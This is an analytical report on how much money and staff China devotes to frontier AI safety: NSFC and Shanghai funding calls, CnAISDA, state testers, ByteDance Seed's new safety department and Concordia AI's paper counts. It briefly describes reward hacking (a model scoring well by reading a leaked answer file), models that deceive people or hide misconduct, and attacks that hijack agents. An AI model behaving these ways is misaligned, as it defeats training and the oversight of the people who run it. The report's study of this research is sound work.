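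The NSFC also funds ideas that ordinary reviewers would probably reject. Its *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026) offers 1 to 10 million yuan for important, risky research on which experts disagree. A study of how models escape control might qualify, since Chinese experts disagree about how soon the danger will come. Project suggestions were due on 19 September 2026, five days after TC260 issued Framework 3.0.

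The National Science and Technology Major Project on New-Generation AI (the AI Major Project) publishes less about its funding. When its 2026 call came out in June, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) told researchers to log in or write to the grants office for the full guide. That guide, the 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), gives no grant amounts but requires at least four yuan of matching funds for every yuan from the central government.

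The matching rule probably works against research on loss of control. A local government or company has more reason to pay for software that makes scientists more productive than for a study that could show its own model deceiving its testers.

### From value alignment to fusion reactors

The NSFC was funding alignment research before TC260 issued its first Framework. In January 2024 the NSFC invited applications for six one-year projects on generative AI, worth 500,000 yuan each. One of the six topics in its *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南* (2024) was how to align large models with human values and safety requirements, using methods that had to generalise well and withstand attacks. Another was how to automatically evaluate a model's output, including whether it was accurate, useful and harmless.

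The December 2024 call was more than ten times as large, offering 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 two-year projects. The NSFC's *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024) lists twelve topics, three of them under the heading of AI governance and safety. The NSFC counted incomplete governance and safety rules among the weaknesses of Chinese AI, along with a lack of original results, poor data and high computing costs. It wanted the research as a whole to make Chinese AI more competitive internationally.

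In April 2025 Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会), together with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, offered money for basic research on "general AI large models". *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) lists nine technical topics. For each topic, up to two projects could win 500,000 yuan, and the better one could later get another million. One topic was identifying AI-generated text, images and video, and another was tracing a model's answers back to the knowledge behind them.

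Shanghai also funded models that keep evolving on their own and agents with "higher-level autonomy". A year later, TC260 warned about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee. The Shanghai projects were much more modest, since their models were meant to learn from new information and feedback, not to design their successors. The city required applicants to assess the ethical risks of their own projects, but it had no funding topic on how to keep more autonomous AI under control.

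The NSFC's programme on explainable AI has no topics on alignment for 2026, although it should be a more likely place to find them. The NSFC set it up because deep learning is hard to explain, not very robust and too dependent on data. The topics in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) include designing fusion reactors, diagnosing disease from tissue samples, and developing aircraft and rocket engines. For that year, the NSFC planned about five key projects at 2 million yuan and four integrated ones at 3 to 5 million.

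One integrated project comes close to interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. It covers how neural networks develop a tendency to memorise or to reason, with experiments on models of at least a billion parameters. Its stated purpose is to improve training and develop a better architecture than the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Safety researchers might use the results, but the NSFC did not choose the project for that reason.

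This emphasis on science goes back to at least 2023, when medicine, biology and physics were prominent in the NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). The NSFC again funded uses of AI in biology, health and materials science under its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), from the University of Marburg, describes the 2026 call as part of a long-term strategy to bring AI into every scientific discipline, although individual grants are fairly modest.

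The AI Major Project has the same priority. Its 2026 guide allows up to 43 projects, all meant to help scientists make discoveries. The only three safety projects fall under the "safe and trustworthy" service platform, whose heading contains *anquan*. Three teams will compete to build tools that catch scientific hallucinations, such as invented references or impossible experiments. The tools must detect at least 90 percent of fake citations and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15 percent.

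The table lists the topics closest to frontier risk. All amounts are in yuan.

| Call | Topic | Money on offer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, January 2024 | Aligning large models with human values and safety | 6 projects at 500,000, across six topics | Borderline |
| NSFC, January 2024 | Automatic evaluation of model output | Same call | General reliability |
| NSFC, December 2024 | Safety evaluation of AI agents | 35 million for 10–15 projects, across twelve topics | Borderline |
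| NSFC, December 2024 | Intrinsic safety and controllability of models | Same call | Borderline |
| NSFC, December 2024 | Identifying generated content; aligning models with values and ethics | Same call | Partly content security, partly borderline |
| Shanghai, April 2025 | Tracing a model's answers to their sources | Up to 2 projects at 500,000 | General reliability |
| Shanghai, April 2025 | Identifying AI-generated content | Up to 2 projects at 500,000 | Content security |
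| NSFC, early 2026 | How neural networks learn, and new architectures | About 4 projects at 3–5 million, across four topics | General reliability |
| AI Major Project, June 2026 | Detecting and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 projects, amount not given | General reliability |

### The borderline topics

Despite its title, the topic "Intrinsic safety and controllability" is only partly relevant to loss of control. The NSFC wanted methods for analysing individual neurons and for detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour, but much of the topic is about protecting the copyright of large models with watermarks and digital fingerprints. Those methods would help a company prove that a rival had copied its model, but wouldn't stop the model from escaping.

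The agent topic is the closest to frontier risk. The NSFC asked researchers to measure safety and privacy risks in how a single agent perceives and plans, and in how several agents work together. But the text emphasises attacks on agents, and a hijacked agent is a different problem from one that disobeys its user without outside interference. A good team could study both in one project.

"Value alignment" is harder to classify because its purpose depends on whose values the researchers have in mind. A method that makes a model reliably follow human intentions would help prevent loss of control, but it could also train a chatbot to give politically acceptable answers. The NSFC's December 2024 guide combined value alignment with the identification of AI-generated content, fairness and red-teaming in one topic, so it doesn't show how much money was for each.

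Identifying AI-generated content could fall into more than one category. The NSFC and Shanghai may want it to catch fraud as well as to enforce rules on political content. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counts watermarking and deepfake detection as frontier safety research, under "systemic safety". By that definition, Shanghai funded frontier safety in 2025, but identifying AI-generated content has little to do with frontier risk in the narrower sense.

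### What share of one call went to safety

The December 2024 call is the best basis for a ratio because the NSFC published a total of 35 million yuan and listed the safety topics separately. It did not set an amount for each of the twelve topics, but an equal split would give each about 2.9 million yuan.

| What counts as frontier safety | Amount (yuan) | Share of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Only topics that name loss of control | 0 | 0% |
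| Agent evaluation | 2.9 million | 8% |
| Agent evaluation and controllability | 5.8 million | 17% |
| All three governance and safety topics | 8.75 million | 25% |

The share ranges from nothing to a quarter depending only on the definition. The equal division adds more uncertainty, because the NSFC planned only 10 to 15 projects. It might have funded no project on the agent topic, or two of the largest, which would raise the topic's share from 8 to 17 percent.

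The highest figure also overstates frontier-safety research because it includes the work on copyright, fairness and AI-generated content. Safety also had a larger place in this call than in any other in the sample. Adding the three other calls that published amounts brings the total to between 69 and 77 million yuan. The borderline safety topics, including the alignment topic of January 2024, account for about 12 to 13 percent of that total.

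Chinese experts were discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research by spring 2024, according to Concordia. A minimum would mean little without agreement on what counts as safety research, because a ministry could meet it by relabelling existing work on watermarks.

These figures are hard to explain if sincere concern is a main driver of research funding. A worried government would probably have funded research on loss of control by name at least once by 2026, since the NSFC had shown that it could create a special call and collect applications within weeks. Diplomatic positioning doesn't explain the money for alignment very well either, since few foreigners read Chinese application guides. Small grants on neighbouring topics are roughly consistent with forward hedging, but also with the NSFC simply wanting better chatbots.

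All five AI calls came out before the Hugging Face and sandbox incidents of summer 2026, so they can't show whether funding grows in response, as the hedging explanation predicts. The NSFC's 2027 guides can be used to check this, because its information science department was collecting proposals for major projects until 21 September, soon after the incidents and a week after Framework 3.0 was released.

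### The British comparison

The British government explicitly funds alignment research through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The project's first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*), an average of £450,000 each. At roughly nine yuan to the pound, the round was worth about 240 million yuan, nearly 28 times the most generous count for the December 2024 call, 8.75 million yuan.

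The comparison is unfair to China in some ways. The British figure comes from a programme devoted to alignment, while the Chinese one comes from a single call on AI in general. The NSFC's amounts cover only direct project costs. Some of the British money is private. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Canadian and Australian government bodies supported the programme too.

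Even so, these differences don't easily explain such a large gap. In the second round, which Cummings expected in summer 2026, a single British grant could be as large as £1 million, about as much as all three Chinese safety topics would have received together.

The two funders also describe the work differently. UK AISI lists a project that uses one AI component to propose hypotheses and another to check them. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals. This is research on loss of control under almost any definition. No topic in the Chinese sample describes the problem so directly, though a Chinese researcher could have proposed a similar project under the heading of agent safety.

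### Money that the calls do not show

State laboratories can decide how to spend part of their money. Applicants to the Shanghai call had to budget under the rules of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own basic research fund, and the laboratory negotiated results and tests with the winners. The city didn't state how large the fund was or what else it paid for.

Other institutions run funding calls for their own staff. The 北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心, a national centre at Tsinghua University, offers its researchers 1 million yuan per project in its *2026年度交叉创新群体揭榜挂帅项目申请指南* (2026). One topic is a system of AI agents that helps design computer chips. Many internal calls probably never appear online, though this one did.

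Beijing's funding calls are public but hard to survey because they contain many narrow problems from different fields. One topic in the joint funds of the city's natural science foundation (北京市自然科学基金, 2026) is how to run large models efficiently in offices. In a second batch, some small projects receive 300,000 yuan over two years. A grant of that size could pay for a few experiments on deceptive models, and a search for large national programmes would miss it.

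Secret research is harder still to find. Shanghai prohibited applications that contained classified material, so a team working on secret models would have needed another source of money. The military does publish some funding calls. The *2026年度开放基金指南* (2026), from the 大数据与决策国家级重点实验室 at the National University of Defense Technology, listed twelve topics in September 2026. They include agents that evolve by themselves while analysing data, trustworthy decisions by groups of agents, and tools for military command, but not loss of control. The armed forces have an obvious interest in AI that obeys orders, and they may be studying loss of control in secret.

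Company spending doesn't appear in the calls either, apart from the money that companies add to NSFC joint funds. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. No published figure shows how much of the money reached AI safety. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". If 0.1% of the donations for science went to AI safety, that would be 14.6 million yuan, more than the highest estimate of what the three safety topics of December 2024 received.

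Scientists may name projects to match open funding calls, which can make public spending on frontier risk look lower or higher than it is. Spending can look too low when a scientist who worries about loss of control calls the work "agent reliability," and too high when another adds "safety" to a project on watermarks.

There is probably more money than the calls suggest, because the research is growing. EconoTimes reports that Concordia's count of Chinese frontier-safety papers rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. A handful of small grants seem unlikely to have paid for all of them. Universities, state laboratories and companies must have covered much of the cost from their own budgets, or researchers used grants won for other work.

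## Which institutes work on frontier risk, and with how many people

Most people who study frontier risk in China work for organisations that mainly do something else, such as universities, model developers or ministries' think tanks. They are hard to count because their salaries come out of general budgets. Analysts have described the institutes' leaders and projects in some detail but seldom say how many people work there.

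| Body | Started | Backing | Work on safety | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Existing institutions, with government support of an unclear kind | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Apparently none of its own in mid-2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Government | Builds models and the tools for testing them | No figure for safety |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 2024 | Operates at city level | Classifies frontier risks and tests models | No figure |
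| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark | 2024 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tests companies' models | No figure |
| TC260's AI safety working group | March 2026 | TC260 | Plans and drafts standards | A chair and four vice-chairs, all with jobs elsewhere |
| ByteDance Seed's safety department | October 2026 | ByteDance | Makes the company's own models safer | Ten vacancies, plus transferred employees |

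### What CnAISDA is for

CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it as a coalition that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Each keeps its independence, and the government doesn't have to choose one of them as the national champion.

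The British and American institutes test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. CnAISDA showed few signs of similar work. Singer and his co-authors found no separate staff, research teams or budget. CnAISDA's website was only in English and listed Tsinghua's telephone number and address. Its name puts "safety" before "development" for English readers and after it for Chinese readers.

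The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is harder to explain as diplomatic positioning than the rest of this evidence. It called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning of AI systems that could threaten human survival. Other governments were losing interest in catastrophic risks by then. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. If China had only wanted a place in international discussions, it could have taken the same approach as France.

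The English text calls for "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese calls only for early warning. A threshold is a bigger commitment because someone can check whether a model has crossed it. Both versions encourage countries to invest more in safety research, though CnAISDA itself had no visible budget for it.

The China Center for Information Industry Development is an odd member for a safety institute. It is a research and service body under the industry ministry, and it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or that it might be there to speak for development, which would mean the government gave the industry a voice inside the body meant to address its risks.

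### Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He runs two institutes at Tsinghua and helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed several warnings about existential risk. He has been just as blunt in China, saying at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

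Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. He chaired the committee that produced the 2021 ethical norms, so his interest in the subject predates the international summits.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, runs a security policy centre at Tsinghua. She doesn't appear on CnAISDA's website, but she presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes in Paris and again in a Hong Kong newspaper article. In that article she also disagreed with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about open-source models. She accepted that people might misuse them more easily, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. The argument is respectable, but it also suits China's interests, since Chinese companies release many open-source models.

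Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and Singer and colleagues found this credible. They could not establish what the support consisted of or which ministry gave it, though they thought it might be the NDRC. The source matters because the NDRC could turn the coalition into an institute with paid staff, while support from the foreign ministry would suggest that the government wanted CnAISDA to serve as a delegation.

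The idea of a coalition apparently came from the experts. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and by the following summer several Chinese groups were competing to become China's counterpart. Some founded institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September 2024, five months before the launch in Paris, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A coalition was a way to end the competition without choosing one group over the others.

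The founders seem sincerely worried about AI, while Singer and colleagues judge that their government mostly wanted to take part in the global discussion. Such an institution can do useful work as long as both the founders and the government get what they want from it, but it is in a weak position to demand anything from Chinese companies.

In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. It also reissued the safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second, according to AI Frontiers. CnAISDA had no power to make the company sign.

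### The British institute

Singer and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £50 million a year (about 450 million yuan) and its full-time staff at more than 100. Its Chinese counterpart has a website and some distinguished people who also hold other jobs. The figures date from June 2025, and both institutes may have changed since.

Comparing CnAISDA directly with the British institute exaggerates the gap in staff, because CnAISDA's members have staff even if CnAISDA itself doesn't. If five of them each had 20 people working full-time on frontier risk, they would match the British institute. Singer and colleagues don't estimate the members' staff, so the real difference could be very large or fairly small.

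China is also not alone in choosing a coalition over a single institute like Britain's. Canada, France and India have likewise spread the job across existing organisations. A single institute is vulnerable because one government can neglect it. The founding director of the American institute resigned soon after President Trump took office in January 2025, and by June the Commerce Department had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

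### The case for counting the whole network

Paul Triolo, who contributed to the conference report by Graylin and colleagues, says Beijing is assembling a network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and model evaluators that share the work on AI safety. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have asked the wrong question. China also governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology through overlapping institutions, so the lack of a central institute may only reflect how the Chinese state usually organises things.

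Triolo is right that CnAISDA's lack of a payroll doesn't prove that nobody is working on frontier risk. But almost any organisation with an interest in AI could count as part of a network, so the strength of his argument depends on what the individual organisations do.

Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier systems, because it trains large models itself. People who have built such models already know what thorough testing involves. Testers need more than access to a public chatbot, and may need saved copies of the model from different stages of training or records of what happens inside it as it produces an answer. They also need to know how a test can leak into the training data and make the model look better than it is.

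The laboratory develops OpenCompass, a system that runs models through hundreds of tests, and has an AI safety research programme called AI45. Counting everyone on both as frontier-risk staff would overstate the number, because OpenCompass is a general tool for comparing models, and an engineer who maintains its tests of Chinese or mathematics is not working on loss of control.

Triolo also points out that the Shanghai laboratory's roles combine awkwardly, since it develops frontier models, receives government support and has commercial interests, but might also evaluate its competitors. He sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory has the skills to test other developers' models, as the British institute was designed to do, but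 apparently lacks the authority.

The Beijing institutes focus more on which risks to test for. Zeng Yi directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Singer and colleagues compare to a safety institute for the municipality. His group studies autonomous agents and catastrophic, even existential, risks, and has built a set of tests for them. Its remit is the closest to frontier risk of any body in the table. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua works on international evaluation standards and cooperation between countries, so its staff are mainly policy researchers.

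Triolo thinks Shanghai builds the evaluation systems while Beijing decides what to measure. He acknowledges that nobody has yet combined the two into a trusted, independent national evaluator.

### Testers and committees

CAICT has the clearest state mandate to test models. Its AI Safety Benchmark dates from 2024. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, added a frontier safety category that covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse. Companies register for the tests and receive certificates, according to ChinAI.

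A benchmark can include a category that nobody is working on. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* notes that CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list of categories. CAICT's testers may have been working on deception without publishing, but their visible work was on products that companies wanted to certify.

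Other state testing has similar priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project from July 2026 on problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. These problems are real, and civil servants can justify to ministers why they need solving this year.

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had done most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of its four vice-chairs, Wei Kai, comes from CAICT. The others come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

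At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later, TC260 published its six priorities for the year: human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, data protection, grading the security of AI applications, and assessing how well organisations manage AI security. Work on agents and guardrails could help people keep control of AI, but none of the priorities mentions loss of control. Three of Zhou's four deputies come from cybersecurity and policing, so he may find it easier to get agreement on work to counter hacking than on work to address deceptive models.

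WG9 is a committee, and the people on it are employed elsewhere, so creating it gave experts a place to meet but didn't add any researchers. A standards committee doesn't need many employees, and the British one probably doesn't have many either. Concordia AI, one of WG9's newer members, now helps write some of the standards it reports on.

Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same Shanghai conference as Triolo but gave a much less encouraging account. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules, and that developers already considered the existing rules a burden. Loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, although some safety institutions were giving it more attention. His contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information.

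The two accounts are compatible, because a small, capable group of specialists could easily exist in an industry that mostly ignores them. Triolo mostly describes organisations dedicated to safety, and he spoke on a conference panel about international cooperation, where people tend to favour it. Graylin reports more from companies and people around the regulators.

### ByteDance hires ten people

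Company laboratories have the best models and a large share of the talent, so a handful of safety researchers there might matter more than a big institute without access to those models. In October 2026, ByteDance announced a new safety department in Seed, its AI research unit. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper that had seen an internal email, reported that Seed was the first frontier laboratory in China to create a separate department for safety and alignment.

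*字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) reports that other Chinese model developers had mostly left safety and alignment work to company-wide compliance systems. This matters because compliance officers usually check whether a finished product breaks a rule, while alignment researchers try to change how a model behaves during training. Yan Lin, who heads the new department, reports directly to the head of Seed.

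On 14 October Seed advertised for ten researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) calls this a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. Seed promised the team computing power and other resources comparable to those of its frontier-model developers. If ByteDance keeps that promise, these resources will be worth more than the ten salaries, because experiments on large models are expensive and a safety team without enough computing power has to rely on other people's results.

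The job description is serious. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) lists three lines of work:

- writing rules for how models should behave and building a system to evaluate them
- finding better safety methods for every stage of training, partly by having models attack and defend against one another automatically
- preparing for unknown risks, with ways to monitor and block dangerous behaviour and trace its causes

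The new department at ByteDance's Seed will work on frontier risk. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that it will try to prevent risks from models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities.

However, some of the department's staff already work at ByteDance. Its existing Responsible AI team is moving into the department, along with some members of the Chat team. Comparing the department's headcount in 2027 with zero in 2025 would therefore count these transfers as growth. Some of the ten recruits may also work in California, and whether to include them in a count of China's safety researchers depends on the purpose of the count.

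ByteDance openly gives a commercial reason for the department. Seed says that safety and alignment will decide whether companies can use its models on a large scale. This is a good reason for ByteDance, and it might make the department last longer than one that depended on a worried founder. But it also makes the department better evidence of what customers want than of what the government fears.

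### Five to ten people per company

The only estimate of the size of the other company teams is in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026). CMLKevin and Sun write that, as far as they know, the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They hope to work with these teams. They also run a Chinese AI safety community and teach courses, and many of their students work at these companies.

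They want to place their own staff inside the laboratories to look for reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, for example by reading the answer in a file left there by mistake. CMLKevin and Sun say two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released for one of its models leaked information this way. They worry that a model rewarded for cheating in training will learn to cheat more generally.

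They were asking for donations, investment and research partners, so a low estimate helps their case. A company with a hundred alignment researchers would hardly need them. They don't explain how they reached the number or which companies it covers. It's also unclear who counts, since a person who filters violent images and an engineer who teaches a model to follow instructions both reduce harm in some sense.

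Still, they have better contacts than most outsiders, and their explanation for the low number is believable. They report that project leads want senior researchers to make models more capable, and that many people in the laboratories consider slower development too great a sacrifice. This agrees with what Graylin heard in Shanghai. It would also explain why ByteDance's announcement made the news, since ten new researchers would at least double a typical team.

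The estimate gives a rough idea of scale even if it is off by a factor of two. If there are eight leading companies, they would have 40 to 80 people in total, or 20 to 160 allowing for that error. The British institute alone had more than 100, in a country that builds far fewer frontier models. However, not all of its staff work on alignment, so counting only those who do would narrow the difference.

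### What a headcount can show

A full-time job is a fairly costly sign of commitment, because the employer pays for it every month and a good machine learning researcher in Beijing could be building products instead. Staff numbers also show whether work can continue when a grant runs out or a famous professor loses interest. They don't show how good the researchers are, whether they have access to the best models, or whether anyone acts on their findings.

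Lists of experts are less informative because the same people appear on many of them. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the director of the Beijing institute, a member of the national committee on AI governance and one of the figures behind CnAISDA, so a headcount across those four organisations would include him four times. Zhou Bowen would be counted twice, under the Shanghai AI Laboratory and WG9, as would Wei Kai, under CAICT and WG9. Including CnAISDA and WG9 adds no new people to a total that already covers their members' employers.

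Counting each part-time researcher as one person inflates the total further. If an institute's website lists forty experts who each spend one day a week on frontier risk, their combined effort equals that of eight full-time researchers.

University researchers are the hardest to count. In 2024 Concordia AI identified eleven key safety research groups in China, most of them at universities, and EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the groups were still concentrated there. A university group consists largely of students, who may write one paper on deceptive models, another on image recognition, and then leave for a company. Such groups are excellent for training people but give a funder little assurance that the same team will still be studying the problem in five years.

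Counts of safety staff can also be too low, because they leave out engineers who do alignment work within ordinary model teams. ByteDance's Responsible AI team existed before October 2026, but most foreign observers had no reason to notice it until then.

Concordia AI, a small organisation outside the state and the large companies, gave one of the few firm numbers. In spring 2026 it said it would soon add seven employees for research, events, safety testing and other work. If CMLKevin and Sun are right, a leading Chinese AI company had about that many people working on alignment.

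CnAISDA has a diplomat and famous scientists, which is almost exactly what we would expect from diplomatic positioning. The wider network fits forward hedging better, because China has a core of people who can test models, a longer list of experts it can consult, and committees that could move quickly if instructed. Sincere concern among top leaders should have produced at least one state team with a public mandate to work on loss of control, its own computers, and the power to examine companies' models. Zeng Yi's institute has something like that mandate, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the computers.

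If the government is hedging against frontier risk, it should also have started hiring after the incidents of summer 2026. The clearest expansion since then has been at ByteDance, which has a commercial reason to reassure its customers. TC260 set up WG9 several months before the incidents, so it was not a response to them. The main worry at the time was that a popular agent called OpenClaw could leak its users' data.

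## What Chinese researchers publish

In June 2021 the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government, published a seven-page article on how to protect people from artificial general intelligence. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues wrote the article, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), and submitted it nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It came out more than two years before the Bletchley summit and three years before Framework 1.0.

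Gao and his co-authors name three sources of danger: nobody can fully explain how a model works, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and people might be unable to control an AI that became conscious. They propose judging an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. While AGI is still in the laboratory, they want researchers to make models interpretable and strictly limit the values at the core of the system. Once people start using it, their remedies include selecting its motives and giving it human values. The article sets out a research plan and doesn't report an experiment, but much of the later Chinese work fits into some part of that plan.

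The article's early date is evidence that the scientists were sincere, because they had little to gain diplomatically from the subject in 2021. It is much weaker evidence that officials were sincere, since they didn't write the article.

The article is also less of an outsider's warning than it seems. The journal printed it in a series on a national strategy for AI *anquan* and for making the technology "autonomous and controllable", a phrase that usually means independence from foreign suppliers. The preceding article, *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021), discussed AI's effect on content security. So the scientists were advising the state about runaway AGI, but as one of several concerns grouped under *anquan*.

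Three months later, the science ministry's expert committee included human control over AI in its ethical norms, which Sheehan calls the first hint of frontier safety concerns in Chinese policy discussions. Nobody has shown that Gao's article caused the committee to do this. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety. A scientist can believe that AGI would be catastrophic without precautions and also think there is plenty of time to take them, which is close to forward hedging.

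### How Concordia AI counts papers

The most useful count of Chinese safety papers comes from Concordia AI, which has an interest in the field looking healthy but explains its method. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, its staff collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They included only research on large models or AI for science, which left out many safety papers about smaller models.

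The papers were sorted into four main areas. Alignment is about what a model tends to do, and robustness is about whether it withstands attacks. Monitoring includes tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain what happens inside a model. Systemic safety covers wider problems, such as deepfakes and the misuse of AI in science.

By this count, Chinese researchers released about 6 papers a month from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. In the latest edition, released on 14 July 2026, Concordia AI counted 57 papers for April 2026, almost four times the monthly average of spring 2024.

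A single month's count can be misleading, because researchers often release papers in bursts around conference deadlines. But the growth seems real, judging by Concordia AI's other figures. Its database held more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025. About 130 of them date from the first thirteen months, or about 10 a month, and roughly 570 from the next nineteen, or about 30 a month.

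However, the rule about large models probably exaggerates the growth. Suppose a university group found ways to fool image classifiers in 2022 and now uses similar methods to fool chatbots. Concordia would not have counted the group's work in 2022 but would count it today, although the group is no more worried about frontier risk. As more researchers switch to large models, the count will rise even if their interest in safety stays the same.

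Some research is also hard to classify as Chinese or foreign. Concordia's 2024 list of eleven key research groups included one at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory. Concordia left another of the eleven, ByteDance Research, off its map of the groups because the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

### Fifty-seven papers out of how many?

Safety is a small part of Chinese AI research on any plausible estimate of the total. The 57 safety papers from April 2026 would be 5 percent of the country's output if Chinese researchers had released only 1,140 AI papers that month. The real number must be several times higher, since a single large machine learning conference accepts thousands of papers, many of them from China. If the total was 5,700, safety's share was 1 percent.

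Safety remains a small part of Chinese AI research even after a fourfold increase in papers on the subject. This doesn't show that China cares less about safety than other countries do, because the share might be just as small elsewhere.

Comparison with foreign safety research is harder because nobody seems to have counted foreign papers by Concordia's rules. In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader describes a database of safety papers from around the world that an AI model read and organised. Despite the title, the trader concedes that the database is incomplete, especially for 2020 and 2021. Dividing Concordia's total by the size of that database would reflect differences in how the papers were collected as much as differences between countries.

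We can't tell from the growth in Chinese papers whether China is catching up without a count of foreign papers. Concordia's monthly count of Chinese papers rose by 58 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. If the rest of the world's monthly output had risen from 200 papers to 316 over the same period (both numbers are invented), China's share would have stayed at about 15 percent.

Paper counts probably also leave out more American safety research than Chinese. Companies often put such research in blog posts or in the documents that accompany a new model, which these counts miss. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Chinese companies published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts.

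### How many papers are about losing control

The count is much smaller if it includes only research on models that work against the people in charge of them. Concordia's spring 2026 newsletter on agents lists twelve recent technical papers, five with summaries and seven by title only. Two study models that deceive people or hide misconduct. Another two describe safeguards for agents, which would help against a deceptive model but also against an ordinary mistake. Most of the other eight are about attacks by outsiders, safety features that fail after further training, or risks in science.

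| What counts as frontier safety | Papers out of twelve | Same share of the 57 papers in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that work against their operators | 2 | about 10 |
| The above, plus general safeguards for agents | 4 | 19 |
| Everything Concordia lists | 12 | 57 |

These estimates are rough because Concordia chose the twelve papers as highlights, not as a random sample. One of the seven titles, on hidden risks that arise during training, might belong in the top row, which would raise the estimate from 10 to 14. The newsletter was also mainly about agents, so it may contain an unusually large share of papers about them.

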